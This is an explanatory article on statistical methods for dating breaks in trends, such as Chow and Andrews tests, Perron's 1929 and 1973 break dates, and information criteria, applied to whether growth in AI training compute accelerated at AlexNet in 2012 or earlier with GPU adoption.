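# Dating breaks in AI trends to landmark events such as AlexNet, AlphaGo and reasoning models

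## What a trend break is and how its date is found

Researchers track AI progress with quantities that rise over time, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or a model's score on a set of tests. These quantities form trends when plotted against model release dates. A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's level or slope, and the break date is when the new trend begins.

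Charts of AI progress often date a trend break to a famous release. The usual choices are AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012; AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat professional Go players in 2015 and 2016; and the first reasoning models, released in September 2024, which developers train mainly by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A break is prespecified if its date comes from information other than the series being tested, and searched if the analyst chose the date because it fits the series best. The same bend in the data is much weaker evidence of a break when the date came from a search, and the methods for calculating how much weaker come mostly from economics.

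### Logarithmic scales and doubling time

Training compute has grown so much that, on a linear axis, the newest models fill the chart and everything older lies flat along the bottom. Any exponential curve on a linear axis also seems to have an elbow where it suddenly takes off, and the elbow moves whenever someone redraws the chart with a later end date. An analyst who dates breaks by eye from such a chart will find one even when compute has grown at a constant percentage rate.

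On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. With logarithms to base 2, one unit on the vertical axis is one doubling, so the slope is the number of doublings per year and the doubling time in years is one divided by the slope. At a slope of 1, the quantity doubles every year and grows sixteenfold in four years. Doubling the slope to 2 shortens the doubling time to six months and raises the four-year growth to 256-fold. Vertical distances from the line are also measured in doublings, so a model half a doubling above the trend has about 1.4 times the trend value for its date.

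### Level shifts, slope changes and the hinge

A level shift is a one-off jump, after which growth continues at its old rate. If a quantity that doubles yearly jumps fourfold, it stays two doublings, or two years, ahead of its old trend permanently. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate, so the distance from the old trend keeps widening. Soon after the event, the two can be hard to tell apart. If the quantity had instead switched from doubling yearly to doubling every six months, it would reach the same value two years after the break as it would have with the fourfold jump. After four years, it would be four times higher.

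The usual way to model a slope change without a jump is the hinge fit, two straight lines forced to meet at the break date:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, t is time, a is the level of the line at time zero, b is the slope before the break, and T is the break date. The term max(0, t − T) is zero until T and then counts the time since T, so c is the change in slope and b + c is the new slope. If c is zero, there is no break and T has no meaning. Econometricians call this a regression kink model, and Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, worked out how to estimate it when T is unknown.

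Forcing the lines to meet is an assumption that can give wrong results. If an evenly spaced series has a pure level shift at its midpoint, a hinge placed exactly at the jump fits no better than a single straight line, because the slope is the same on both sides. The best-fitting hinge lies to one side of the jump and shows either an acceleration before it or a slowdown after it. These two fits are equally good, even though the slope never changed.

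### Testing a date fixed in advance

The test for a break at a known date carries the name of Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. The manual of the statistics program Stata sets it out as a regression whose coefficients may change by some amount δ after the break date, with "no break" meaning that δ is zero. In practice the analyst fits the data twice, once with a single set of coefficients and once with a separate set on each side of the date, and compares the sums of squared errors. The second fit is never worse, since it has more freedom. What matters is whether it is better by more than chance would produce:

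F = [(SSE₀ − SSE₁) / k] ÷ [SSE₁ / (n − m)]

SSE₀ is the sum of squared errors for the model without the break, and SSE₁ is the sum for the model with the break. k is the number of coefficients that may change at the break, n is the number of observations, and m is the number of coefficients in the model with the break.

For the hinge, only one coefficient, c, is in question. The test divides the estimate of c by its standard error, the typical size of its random error, and squares the result. If the trend did not break, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty in a large sample, so 3.84 is the critical value at the 5% level. That value comes from the ordinary chi-square distribution. *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component* (Perron and Yabu, 2005) presents a test for which this distribution holds whether deviations from the trend die out or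 accumulate, as long as the break date is known.

Economists have tested for breaks at known dates when something outside the data supplies the date. For example, they have tested whether the Federal Reserve set interest rates differently under different chairmen. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) warns that a significant result at the chosen date may reflect a change at some other date. This is because the test compares a break at the chosen date with no break at all, and a trend with no break will usually fit the data poorly even if the actual break was a year away.

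### Searching over all dates

When the date of a possible break is unknown, researchers can compute the test statistic at every candidate date and keep the largest value. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, trace this idea to Richard Quandt, who proposed it in 1960. The date with the largest statistic is usually also the one that leaves the smallest squared errors, so a single search both tests for a break and dates it.

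The trouble is the bar. Each candidate date gives random scatter another chance to look like a break, and the largest of many statistics will often exceed 3.84 in a series that has no break anywhere. Donald Andrews derived the right distribution for the maximum in 1993. Some of his original critical values were too low, and Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, replaced the table with one based on 100,000 simulations. The bar depends on how much of the record the search covers:

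| Dates searched | 5% critical value, one coefficient | 5% critical value, two coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 2% of the record | 4.60 | 6.99 |
| Middle 10% | 5.65 | 8.25 |
| Middle 40% | 7.47 | 10.34 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 80% | 9.11 | 12.17 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

The 3.79 in the first row is the simulated counterpart of the exact 3.84. Analysts commonly leave out 15% of the record at each end of the search, which gives a threshold of 8.68, more than twice the threshold for a known date. A value that high would occur by chance about once in 300 trials at a date fixed in advance, but once in twenty after the search. The threshold rises quickly even when the search is narrow. An analyst who is sure of the rough period and searches only the middle tenth of the record already needs 5.65.

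These figures assume a regression without a time trend. Series with a trend need their own tables of critical values, which became possible when *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) extended the theory to such series. For AI series, 8.68 therefore indicates the approximate size of the correction but should not be used as the exact threshold.

Large-sample theory can also overstate the evidence for a break when the record is short. In the lectures *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) searched for a break in a seven-coefficient forecasting equation for US economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27, for which large-sample theory gave a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then simulated many series with no break and ran the same search on each. The 

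maximum was at least as large as the real one in 10.6% of them, a p-value of 0.106, so the apparent break was no longer significant. Many AI series are even shorter, with a few dozen models compared with Hansen's roughly 200 quarters.

The search also works badly near the ends of a series. With 15% left out at each end, an eight-year series has no candidate dates in its last 14 months, and a break there is hard to detect. This is a problem for AI trends, because the supposed break of most interest is usually the latest one.

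A record may also contain more than one break. Economists then test for one break, then for a second given the first, and so on. Boldea and Hall advise a 1% level for each test when there may be up to five tests, to keep the error rate of the whole procedure at 5%. In many models, a search for a single break will find one of the true dates even when there are several. Casini and Perron point out that this does not hold for breaks in a linear trend, which is the case that matters for charts of AI progress.

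### Why the date can stay uncertain when the break is clear

Suppose a quantity doubles every year for four years and then every six months for four more. It doubles 4 times in the first period and 8 times in the second, or 12 times in total. An analyst places the break six months late, at 4.5 years, and draws the second trend line from there to the same end point.

| Year | True path (doublings) | Late hinge (doublings) | Error |
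|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 5.57 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 7.71 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 10.0 | 9.86 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |

The late hinge is off by at most half a doubling, and by that much only at one moment. It also gives nearly the right speed afterwards, a doubling every 5.6 months instead of every six. If models released at about the same time differ by half a doubling, nobody could see the mistake on the chart. A least-squares fit would make the mistake smaller still, because it can tilt both lines slightly to reduce the gap.

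The evidence that a trend bent can be much stronger than the evidence for when it bent. Suppose sixteen models appear at even intervals over the eight years and scatter around the true path with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Testing the hinge at the true date then gives a statistic of about 22 on average, compared with about 21 at a date six months late and about 19 at a date a year late. All three are well above every one-coefficient critical value in the table, so there is no serious doubt that the trend bent. But the statistic at the true date is less than one point higher than at the date six months late, and dates spanning about two years fit the data acceptably. About seventy models would be needed over the same period for the six-month error to typically lower the statistic by 3.84 points. This illustrates Boldea and Hall's warning that an analyst who tested only the wrong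 date would get a strong result and might take it as confirmation of that date.

*Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models* (Bai, 1997) is the standard account of how the least-squares estimate of a level shift's date varies around the true date. In the simplest case, a jump in an otherwise flat series with independent errors, the 95% confidence interval extends 11 × (scatter ÷ jump)² observations to either side of the estimate. That is about three observations each way if the jump is twice the scatter, and eleven if the two are equal. At four models a year, eleven observations take nearly three years.

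That expression does not include the length of the record. Observations far from a jump help to establish the levels before and after it, but only those close to the jump help to date it. Casini and Perron give the general result that, as a sample grows, the estimate of the break's position as a fraction of the record converges on the true value, but the estimate of the date itself does not. Dates are more precise when the change is larger, but not necessarily when the record is longer.

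Bai's intervals tend to be too narrow in small samples, even for breaks of moderate size. *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks* (Eo and Morley, 2015) compares them with two alternatives. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller's method produces sets that contain the true date about as often as they should but tend to be very wide. Eo and Morley's own method keeps every date that a likelihood-ratio test does not reject. In their simulations, its sets were shorter on average than those from the other two methods and still reliable in small samples.

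The choice of method greatly changes the range of dates estimated for the "Great Moderation", the drop in the volatility of US economic growth in the 1980s. In Hansen's lectures, the search statistic is 15.96 against a 1% critical value of 12.16, which is strong evidence of a break. Bai's method gives a 90% interval from the second to the fourth quarter of 1983. On the same data, Elliott and Müller's method gives an interval from the end of 1980 to the end of 1993. Hansen thought it unclear whether the wider intervals were too wide, and recommended computing both. Someone crediting the break to a particular policy or event of 1983 would have strong support from Bai's interval but almost none from Elliott and Müller's.

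### AIC and BIC

Analysts of AI trends often skip formal tests and compare statistical models by an information criterion, usually Akaike's (AIC) or the Bayesian one (BIC). Each adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of how badly the model fits, and analysts prefer the model with the lowest total. For an ordinary regression, the measure of misfit is n·ln(SSE/n), where n is the number of data points and SSE is the sum of squared errors. The penalty per estimated parameter is 2 under AIC and ln n under BIC, or about 3.9 for a series of fifty AI models. BIC is therefore stricter than AIC when n is at least 8.

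Neither penalty fully accounts for the search over possible break dates. A hinge adds one parameter, the slope change c, so it must improve the fit by 2 under AIC or 3.9 under BIC, on roughly the same scale as the test statistics above. Some analysts also count the date T as a parameter, which raises the requirement to 4 or 7.8. In the case that Andrews tabulated, a search over the middle 70% of the record requires 8.68, and one in ten series without a break exceeds 7.12 by chance. AIC in particular will prefer a broken trend in a good share of series that have no break.

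A break date can fit noise far more easily than an ordinary coefficient can, so statisticians have derived a corrected BIC that, as Boldea and Hall report, penalizes each break date three times as heavily as a coefficient. With fifty models, a single hinge would then have to improve the BIC's fit term by about 15.6. Boldea and Hall find it surprising that applied researchers rarely use the corrected version, but note that its proofs do not yet cover every kind of data.

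No version of either criterion has a term for dates an analyst considered and dropped before fitting anything. A date entered into the formula as a fixed number adds no penalty.

### Dates taken from memorable events

Choosing a break date because it matches a landmark event still counts as searching for the date if the analyst has already seen the chart. Suppose an analyst notices that a chart of model scores steepens somewhere in the second half of 2024, recalls that the first reasoning models came out that September, and tests for a break in September 2024. The software tests only that date, so it compares the statistic with 3.84, the critical value for a date fixed in advance. But the analyst used the chart to choose the date. If the line had bent in early 2023, they would have picked the release of GPT-4, and if it had bent in late 2022, they would have picked ChatGPT. The test therefore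 needs the higher critical value for a searched date.

Choosing a break date from a handful of famous events, rather than from every month on the calendar, lowers the critical value only slightly. With ten candidate events, the standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by ten, which gives a critical value of 7.9. The correction is stricter than necessary because tests at neighbouring dates tend to agree, but the result is still much closer to 8.68 than to 3.84. AI has also had many more than ten releases that someone would call a landmark.

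The 3.84 threshold is right when the break date was chosen independently of the series, for example before the data existed or from a different source. A causal explanation for the date may also justify using this threshold, but an analyst who has seen the chart can usually find one. Pierre Perron faced this objection when he treated the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock as dates chosen independently of the data.

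## How economists argued over the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock

Perron chose 1929 and 1973 as part of an argument about whether output returns to its old path after a recession or stays lower for good. In the 1980s macroeconomists tried to answer this question with long-run data. The answer turned out to depend on whether they allowed the trend to break, and on how they picked the date of the break.

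### Unit roots and fixed trends

One model covers both possibilities:

y(t) = a + b·t + u(t), with u(t) = α·u(t−1) + e(t)

Here y is the logarithm of output, a + b·t is the trend line, u is the gap between output and that line, and e is the current year's shock. α is the share of last year's gap that carries over into this year. If α is 0.8, a recession that pushes output 10% below trend leaves it about 8% below after one year, 3% after five and 1% after ten. If α is 1, the whole gap carries over every year and output has no tendency to return to the trend. Economists say such a series has a unit root. If α is below 1, they call the series trend-stationary.

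The standard test, which David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published in 1979, initially assumes a unit root. The analyst regresses the yearly change in the series on its level the year before and on a time trend. If output tends to catch up after falling below trend, the coefficient on the earlier level is negative, so a strongly negative t-statistic is evidence against a unit root. Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 US macroeconomic series in 1982. According to *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (Byrne and Perman, 2006), Nelson and Plosser could reject a unit root only for the unemployment rate, and many researchers concluded that permanent shocks were widespread.

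### Perron's two dates

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, objected that a single break in the trend can make a trend-stationary series look as if it has a unit root. Suppose output follows a steady trend for 30 years, drops by about 20%, and then follows a lower, parallel trend for another 30. An analyst who fits one straight line to all 60 years will find output above the line for the 20 years before the drop and below it for the 20 years after. These long runs look like shocks that take decades to fade, even if every ordinary recession was over in two years. Perron showed that the problem remains however much data the analyst has.

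Perron put the break into the trend line and then tested the deviations from the broken line. He set out three versions. The first, which he called the "crash" model, shifts the level of the trend. The second changes the slope but keeps the two lines joined, which is the hinge described in the previous section. The third combines the two changes. In each version the analyst supplies the break date. Perron used a level shift at the 1929 crash for the Nelson and Plosser series, and a slope change at the 1973 oil shock for quarterly US output since the Second World War.

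Perron's results reversed Nelson and Plosser's, rejecting a unit root for 11 of the 14 series and for postwar output. The exceptions were consumer prices, interest rates and the velocity of money (the rate at which money changes hands). By Perron's account, most shocks to the US economy had faded, and only the crash and the oil shock had lasting effects.

Perron wrote that his conclusion holds if one is willing to assume that the crash and the slowdown after 1973 were "not realizations of an underlying time-invariant stochastic process" and can be treated as exogenous. Under this assumption, ordinary booms and recessions come from one unchanging random process, but these two events do not. The analyst can then treat them as changes in the trend rather than as noise. The abstract of Perron's 1987 working paper, *The Great Crash, the Oil Prices and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, states the conclusion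 without this condition.

The critical values in Perron's test depend on this assumption about where the events came from, but they are also valid only if the analyst did not use the series to choose the break date. An oil embargo can come from entirely outside the US economy, yet an economist may have put it in the regression because they had seen growth slow down after it.

### The objection that the data had suggested the dates

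Lawrence Christiano argued in a 1988 working paper, published in 1992, that economists look at the data before they choose a break date, so p-values that treat the date as given overstate the evidence for a break. After correcting for this, he found no good reason to abandon an unbroken trend for US output.

Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*, agreed with him. They wrote that a break at the first oil shock is appealing precisely because everyone already knows that slower growth followed it. They did not think that historical research solved the problem either. Bradford DeLong and Lawrence Summers had compared the persistence of US output before the Depression and after the Second World War, using dates from historical evidence. Banerjee and colleagues judged that those dates, like Perron's, arguably depended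 on the data.

Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, reanalysed Perron's series without fixing the break date in advance. They ran a version of Perron's test at every possible break date and kept the date with the most negative t-statistic, the one least favourable to a unit root. To account for this search, they derived the distribution of the minimum t-statistic for a series with a unit root and no break, which gave critical values further below zero than Perron's.

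Robin Lumsdaine and David Papell later extended the search to two breaks. Byrne and Perman collect the results for the 13 series other than unemployment:

| Analysis | Break date | Breaks allowed | Series with unit root rejected, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Plosser (1982) | None | 0 | 0 |
| Perron (1989) | Fixed in advance | 1 | 10 |
| Zivot and Andrews (1992) | Searched | 1 | 3 |
| Lumsdaine and Papell (1997) | Searched | 2 | 5 |

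Zivot and Andrews still rejected a unit root for three of the ten series for which Perron had rejected it: industrial production, nominal output and real output. They got this count using critical values from simulations suited to the actual length of the records. With critical values from large-sample theory, they rejected a unit root for six series.

Banerjee and colleagues searched for breaks in the postwar output of seven rich countries. For five of them, including the United States, they could not reject a unit root, under which shocks have lasting effects on output. Only Japan's output looked stationary around a broken trend. In three of the seven countries, they found a unit root together with a fall in average growth in the early 1970s. The growth slowdown could therefore be real even where Perron's account of recessions failed.

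### What a search costs

The seven series that dropped out when rejections fell from ten to three may or may not have unit roots. A stricter threshold removes some correct rejections along with false ones, and the counts alone cannot separate the two. Longer records gave Perron's view more support. Byrne and Perman report that Dan Ben-David and Papell, using more than a century of data and searching for the break dates, rejected a unit root in 20 of 32 series at the 10% level. Without breaks, they had rejected it in only two, though at the stricter 5% level.

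In *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks* (2007), Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron later made the case against relying on searches for the break date. They write that when a break is present, tests of the Zivot and Andrews type have substantially less power than Perron's, because they make too little use of what is known about the break. An economist who has good independent grounds for a date but searches anyway will therefore miss more of the cases in which output returns to its trend.

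They also found a fault in Zivot and Andrews's null hypothesis, which is a unit root with no break. The test allows for a break only if the series is trend-stationary, so a series with both a unit root and a break fits neither hypothesis. The test may then reject the unit root simply because the trend changed, which makes the three surviving rejections harder to interpret. Perron's original test allowed a break under both hypotheses, so the size of the break could not distort the result.

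Fixing the date risks choosing the wrong one. Carrion-i-Silvestre and colleagues think the date is very likely to be imprecise even when history suggests one. They cite simulations in which a wrong date lowered the power of Perron's tests and made their error rates unreliable. These problems disappear as the record gets longer for series without a trend, but some loss of power remains even in large samples for series with one. So prior knowledge of a date helps only if it is accurate, and "the early 1970s" may not be accurate enough for quarterly data.

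Perron (1997), in *Further evidence on breaking trend functions in macroeconomic variables*, re-examined his own 1989 findings without fixing the break dates and compared several ways of selecting them. Kim and Perron (2009), in *Unit root tests allowing for a break in the trend function*, then developed a test that allows a break at an unknown date under both the null and alternative hypotheses. When there is a break, the test statistic has the same large-sample distribution as it would if the date were known, so the analyst can search for the date and still use the less demanding critical values for a known date.

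That result is much more useful for finding out whether shocks last, where the break is a complication, than for finding out whether there was a break. Carrion-i-Silvestre and colleagues, who extended the method to several breaks, found that their tests had badly distorted error rates when the series had no break, so they added a preliminary test for a change in slope. An analyst who searches for the break date still has to meet a higher threshold in that preliminary test.

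### A searched date with an interval

Perron's 1989 method has another limitation, even if both of his dates were right. Because the analyst chooses the break date, the test cannot give a margin of error for it. A rejection with the break set at 1929 does not show which other years would have produced a similar result.

In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) estimated break dates from the data instead of choosing them in advance. He studied labour productivity in US durable-goods manufacturing, measured as industrial production relative to hours worked. His monthly growth rates ran from March 1947 to April 2001, giving him 650 observations, far more than Perron had for any annual series. Hansen modelled each month's growth as depending on growth in earlier months, and tested whether that relationship, or the size of the random errors around it, had changed at some unknown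 time. He then estimated a date and a confidence interval for each break.

Hansen estimated the interval from the productivity figures alone, so a reader can check whether the date of a supposed cause falls inside it. An economist who starts by assuming a break at a favoured date never makes this check.

### When an event counts as outside the data

Both sides came to accept the same statistical rule. Carrion-i-Silvestre and colleagues, including Perron, state that Perron's original critical values are valid only if the analyst chose the break date independently of the series, not through a systematic search. They add that historical facts can often guide an independent choice. Christiano argued that economists who consult history have usually seen the data too, and that no formula can measure how much the data influenced them.

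One way to judge a break date is to ask whether the analyst would have picked it even if the series had shown no change there. German unification, which Byrne and Perman mention as an obvious break date in a study of German monetary policy, does well on this test. The country itself changed on a known date, and a researcher would have allowed for a break there whichever way the figures moved.

The 1973 oil shock is a harder case. Its cause was largely outside the US economy, since Arab oil producers cut supply for political reasons. But the United States had also ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, and oil prices jumped again in 1979. An economist who had never seen the growth figures would have had little reason to date a single break to 1973 rather than to 1971 or 1979. The oil shock stands out in economic history partly because growth was slower afterwards, which is what the test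 is meant to establish.

The 1929 crash is harder to treat as exogenous than the 1973 oil shock, because a stock-market collapse and the depression after it are at least partly caused by the economy itself. Economists know when the crash happened, but they doubt whether its effect on output was permanent. *Is There a Trend Break in US GNP* notes that, in standard economic theory, wars and depressions have large but temporary effects on output. In the paper's simulations of such an economy, the Zivot and Andrews test very often wrongly identified the temporary slump as a break in the trend. An event may therefore clearly move a series without changing its trend, even if nobody picked the event from the data.

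## AlexNet and the 2012 break in training compute

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers, at the University of Toronto. They trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. In September 2012 it won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs, beating more traditional methods by a wide margin. Many researchers date the start of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, to that result.

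Charts of training compute often show a change in slope at 2012. Compute doubled about every two years before then and every few months afterward. The acceleration is not in dispute, but the case for dating it to 2012 is weaker.

### OpenAI's chart

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the training compute of 15 systems released from 2012 to 2017. They chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. For AlexNet, they multiplied 1.2 million images by 90 training passes, 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, two operations per multiply-add, and a factor of three for the forward and backward steps of training, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A second estimate, based on the number of GPUs, their peak speed and the training time, differed by less than 10%.

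The best-fitting line had a doubling time of 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. If compute had doubled every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold.

OpenAI's 2018 chart could not show a break in 2012 because it contained no systems from before 2012. OpenAI divided the chart by eye into four eras, with boundaries at 2012, 2014 and 2016, and explained the first boundary by saying that few machine-learning researchers had used graphics processors before then. The evidence for a break came in November 2019, when Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI added about ten older systems, beginning with the perceptron of 1959. The compute used to train these older systems had doubled about every two years. OpenAI concluded that there were two eras, divided at about 2012, but did not report searching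 for the date or testing it.

The boundary therefore fell exactly where the older batch of data ended and the newer one began. The newer estimates aimed to be within a factor of two or three of the truth, and the older ones only within a factor of ten. Errors of that size are too small to make a two-year doubling time look like a 3.4-month one. But if the old trend line were ten times too low or too high around 2012, the point where the two lines meet would move by about a year. The older batch also includes a network that broke the record for reading handwritten digits in 2010. Its makers had trained it on a graphics card, so OpenAI's own data include at least one system trained this way from the era when such systems were supposedly rare.

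### Moving the boundary to 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Systems usually qualified because they had more than 1,000 citations, were historically important, made a major advance on earlier results or were deployed in a notable setting. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The next section covers a group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, that the paper treats separately.

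They wrote that it was unclear when the faster era began, and they saw no noticeable jump in the data. They tried two boundaries and fitted a separate line on each side:

| Boundary | Systems before / after | Doubling time before, months (95% interval) | Doubling time after, months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2010 | 19 / 98 | 21.3 (16.2–31.3) | 5.6 (5.0–6.2) |
| Start of 2012 | 26 / 91 | 19.6 (15.6–25.0) | 5.7 (4.9–6.7) |

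Moving the boundary by two years reassigns seven systems and changes the later doubling time by about three days. With either boundary, the intervals before and after are far apart, so the slope clearly changed, but the comparison provides almost no evidence about when it changed.

The levels of the fitted lines are better evidence for the date. With the 2010 boundary, the early line ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and the later one starts at about 10¹⁵, five times higher. With the 2012 boundary, the early line ends at about 3 × 10¹⁵ and the later one starts at about 10¹⁷, roughly thirty times higher. Systems from the same year vary enough to hide a fivefold jump, but a thirtyfold jump should be easier to see, and Sevilla and colleagues saw no such jump.

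When extended, the lines cross in about 2008 or 2009 with either boundary. This estimate is rough because the published values have one significant digit, there are few early systems, and a proper hinge fit would re-estimate both slopes. Still, if the growth rate changed without a jump in compute itself, these fits suggest a break some years before AlexNet.

Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 for historical reasons, not because it fitted best. They argued that earlier systems had most of the features that made AlexNet notable. Some models from the early 2000s were at least as large, and by 2010 some networks were about as deep. Researchers had trained networks on graphics processors for years, and several of those networks had beaten the best earlier methods. Speech-recognition researchers had also accepted deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before the ImageNet contest.

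This makes 2010 closer to a prespecified break than OpenAI's 2012, since most of the argument concerns methods and results, not compute. The date is not fully independent of the compute data, because the authors had also studied those data and larger models generally need more compute to train. They treated the date as approximate. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary from the research group that several of them founded, puts the start of the era "somewhere between 2010 and 2012".

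There may also be no single break date. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, a follow-up from 2024, notes that the difference in growth before and after 2010 could reflect a smooth acceleration over many decades. A hinge model fitted to such a series would still give a break date, but the date would depend on which years the analyst included.

### Why the two studies found different growth rates

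Sevilla and colleagues had more systems than OpenAI, covered a longer period and treated the largest models separately. To find out which difference mattered, they refitted their data over OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero (DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi) in December 2017. Their 31 systems gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months OpenAI found with 15. The larger sample was therefore not the main reason the two estimates differed.

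Extending the period to February 2022 lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. Keeping the original period but removing the seven largest models gave 4.5 months, with an interval of 3.2 to 7.8 months. Sevilla and colleagues thought either change was enough to explain the discrepancy.

In their figures for all systems, the doubling time was 3.7 months up to December 2017 and 4.5 months after it, but 5.7 months for the whole period, longer than in either part. This can happen because the two fitted lines do not meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. A few very large game-playing systems had pulled up the end of the first line. Points near the ends of a record have the most influence on the slope of a fitted line, and the last two systems on OpenAI's chart were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

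A forecaster in 2018 could not have extended the period, but could have checked how much the slope depended on those two points.

### Graphics processors before AlexNet

The usual explanation for a 2012 break is that researchers began training neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU calculates the colours of many pixels at once by applying the same simple operations to each. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can also do many of these calculations at once.

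Researchers ran neural networks on GPUs well before 2012. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) cites an example from 2004, and Sevilla and colleagues credit a 2005 paper by Dave Steinkraus and colleagues with describing how useful GPUs could be for large models. At that time programmers had to express every calculation as drawing operations, and the gains in speed were modest. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia developed CUDA, which let programmers write code for its GPUs in a language similar to C.

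Two years later, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) used CUDA to train deep belief networks, an early type of deep neural network. Training large networks was up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core processor, and the time for a network with 100 million parameters fell from several weeks to about a day. The earlier networks that the paper listed for comparison had fewer than four million.

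*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, March 2010) reported the record digit-reading result that appears in OpenAI's older batch. The team trained a plain network with an algorithm they called "ancient", and altered copies of the training images to supply more examples. A single GPU made the main training steps 40 times faster, but their best network still took nearly five days to train. Its error rate was 0.35%, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method. Since the algorithm was old, this is good evidence that faster hardware could improve results without a new idea about learning.

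The same group then moved on to convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to. In January 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reported the best published results on two sets of object images in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*. Two of their four graphics cards were GTX 580s, the model AlexNet's makers later used. Replacing an older card with a newer one had by itself made their program two to three times faster. That March, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* reported that graphics cards were more than fifty times faster than standard processors.

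Later in 2011, their networks won a traffic-sign contest with an error rate of 0.56%, compared with 1.19% for people on the same images. Schmidhuber, who belonged to the group and so has an interest in the claim, calls this the first superhuman result in visual pattern recognition in a controlled contest.

By this account, AlexNet came five years after CUDA and at least eight years after the first GPU experiments. Laboratories switched to GPUs at different times, and each generation of cards was faster than the last. If GPUs caused the acceleration, average training compute should have risen gradually above its old trend, starting before 2012. The lines fitted by Sevilla and colleagues are consistent with that but too imprecise to confirm it.

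An analyst who knew this history but had never seen a chart of training compute could reasonably have dated the break to any of four years: 2007, when programming GPUs became practical; 2009, when Raina and colleagues trained a very large network on one; 2010, for the first record with an old algorithm; or 2012, the year of AlexNet. Testing four dates raises the critical value from 3.84 to about 6.2 under the Bonferroni correction from the first section. An acceleration this large would probably exceed that value at all four dates, so a significant result at 2012 would not show that AlexNet's date was better than the other three.

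OpenAI and Sevilla and colleagues disagree about when GPU use became common, which the explanation depends on. OpenAI says that using GPUs for machine learning was uncommon before 2012, while Sevilla and colleagues say that using them to train large models was already common in 2010. Both could be right if a few groups building large networks had switched to GPUs and most other researchers had not. In that case, the break date depends on whether the series follows the largest models or the whole field.

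### The case for 2012

The best argument for dating the break to 2012 is that AlexNet persuaded others to spend more on training. The break would then mark the adoption of GPU training rather than its invention, so the earlier experiments would matter much less.

The arithmetic supports this view. Switching to a GPU speeds up training once. A gain of 40 to 70 times equals five or six doublings of training compute, if researchers use all of it to train larger models rather than to finish sooner. Compute that doubles every six months gains about 1.4 more doublings a year than compute that doubles every 20 months, so the switch could explain about four years of the faster growth. Growth should then have returned to its old rate, but it has stayed fast for more than a decade. The invention of GPU training could therefore explain a level shift, perhaps a gradual one, but the lasting slope change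 needs a cause that keeps operating.

OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers using more and more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It reported that most large results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and most from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. One later project, which searched automatically for good network designs, used 800 GPUs for 28 days.

AlexNet is a plausible trigger for that spending. Cireşan and colleagues had worked with small images, including digits 28 pixels wide and objects 32 pixels wide. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million photographs and won a contest that the field of computer vision followed. The choice of 2012 is also fairly independent of the compute series, because AlexNet is famous for its accuracy and many people would have named that year without looking at training compute.

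The timing fits less well. In OpenAI's estimates, a well-known image network from November 2013 used only about 7% more compute than AlexNet, and DeepMind's Atari-playing program from December 2013 used far less. The first clear increases came in 2014, when a translation system and an image network each used about 15 to 20 times as much as AlexNet. Other laboratories may have needed time to buy hardware and write software, but that delay would put the break in training compute in 2013 or 2014.

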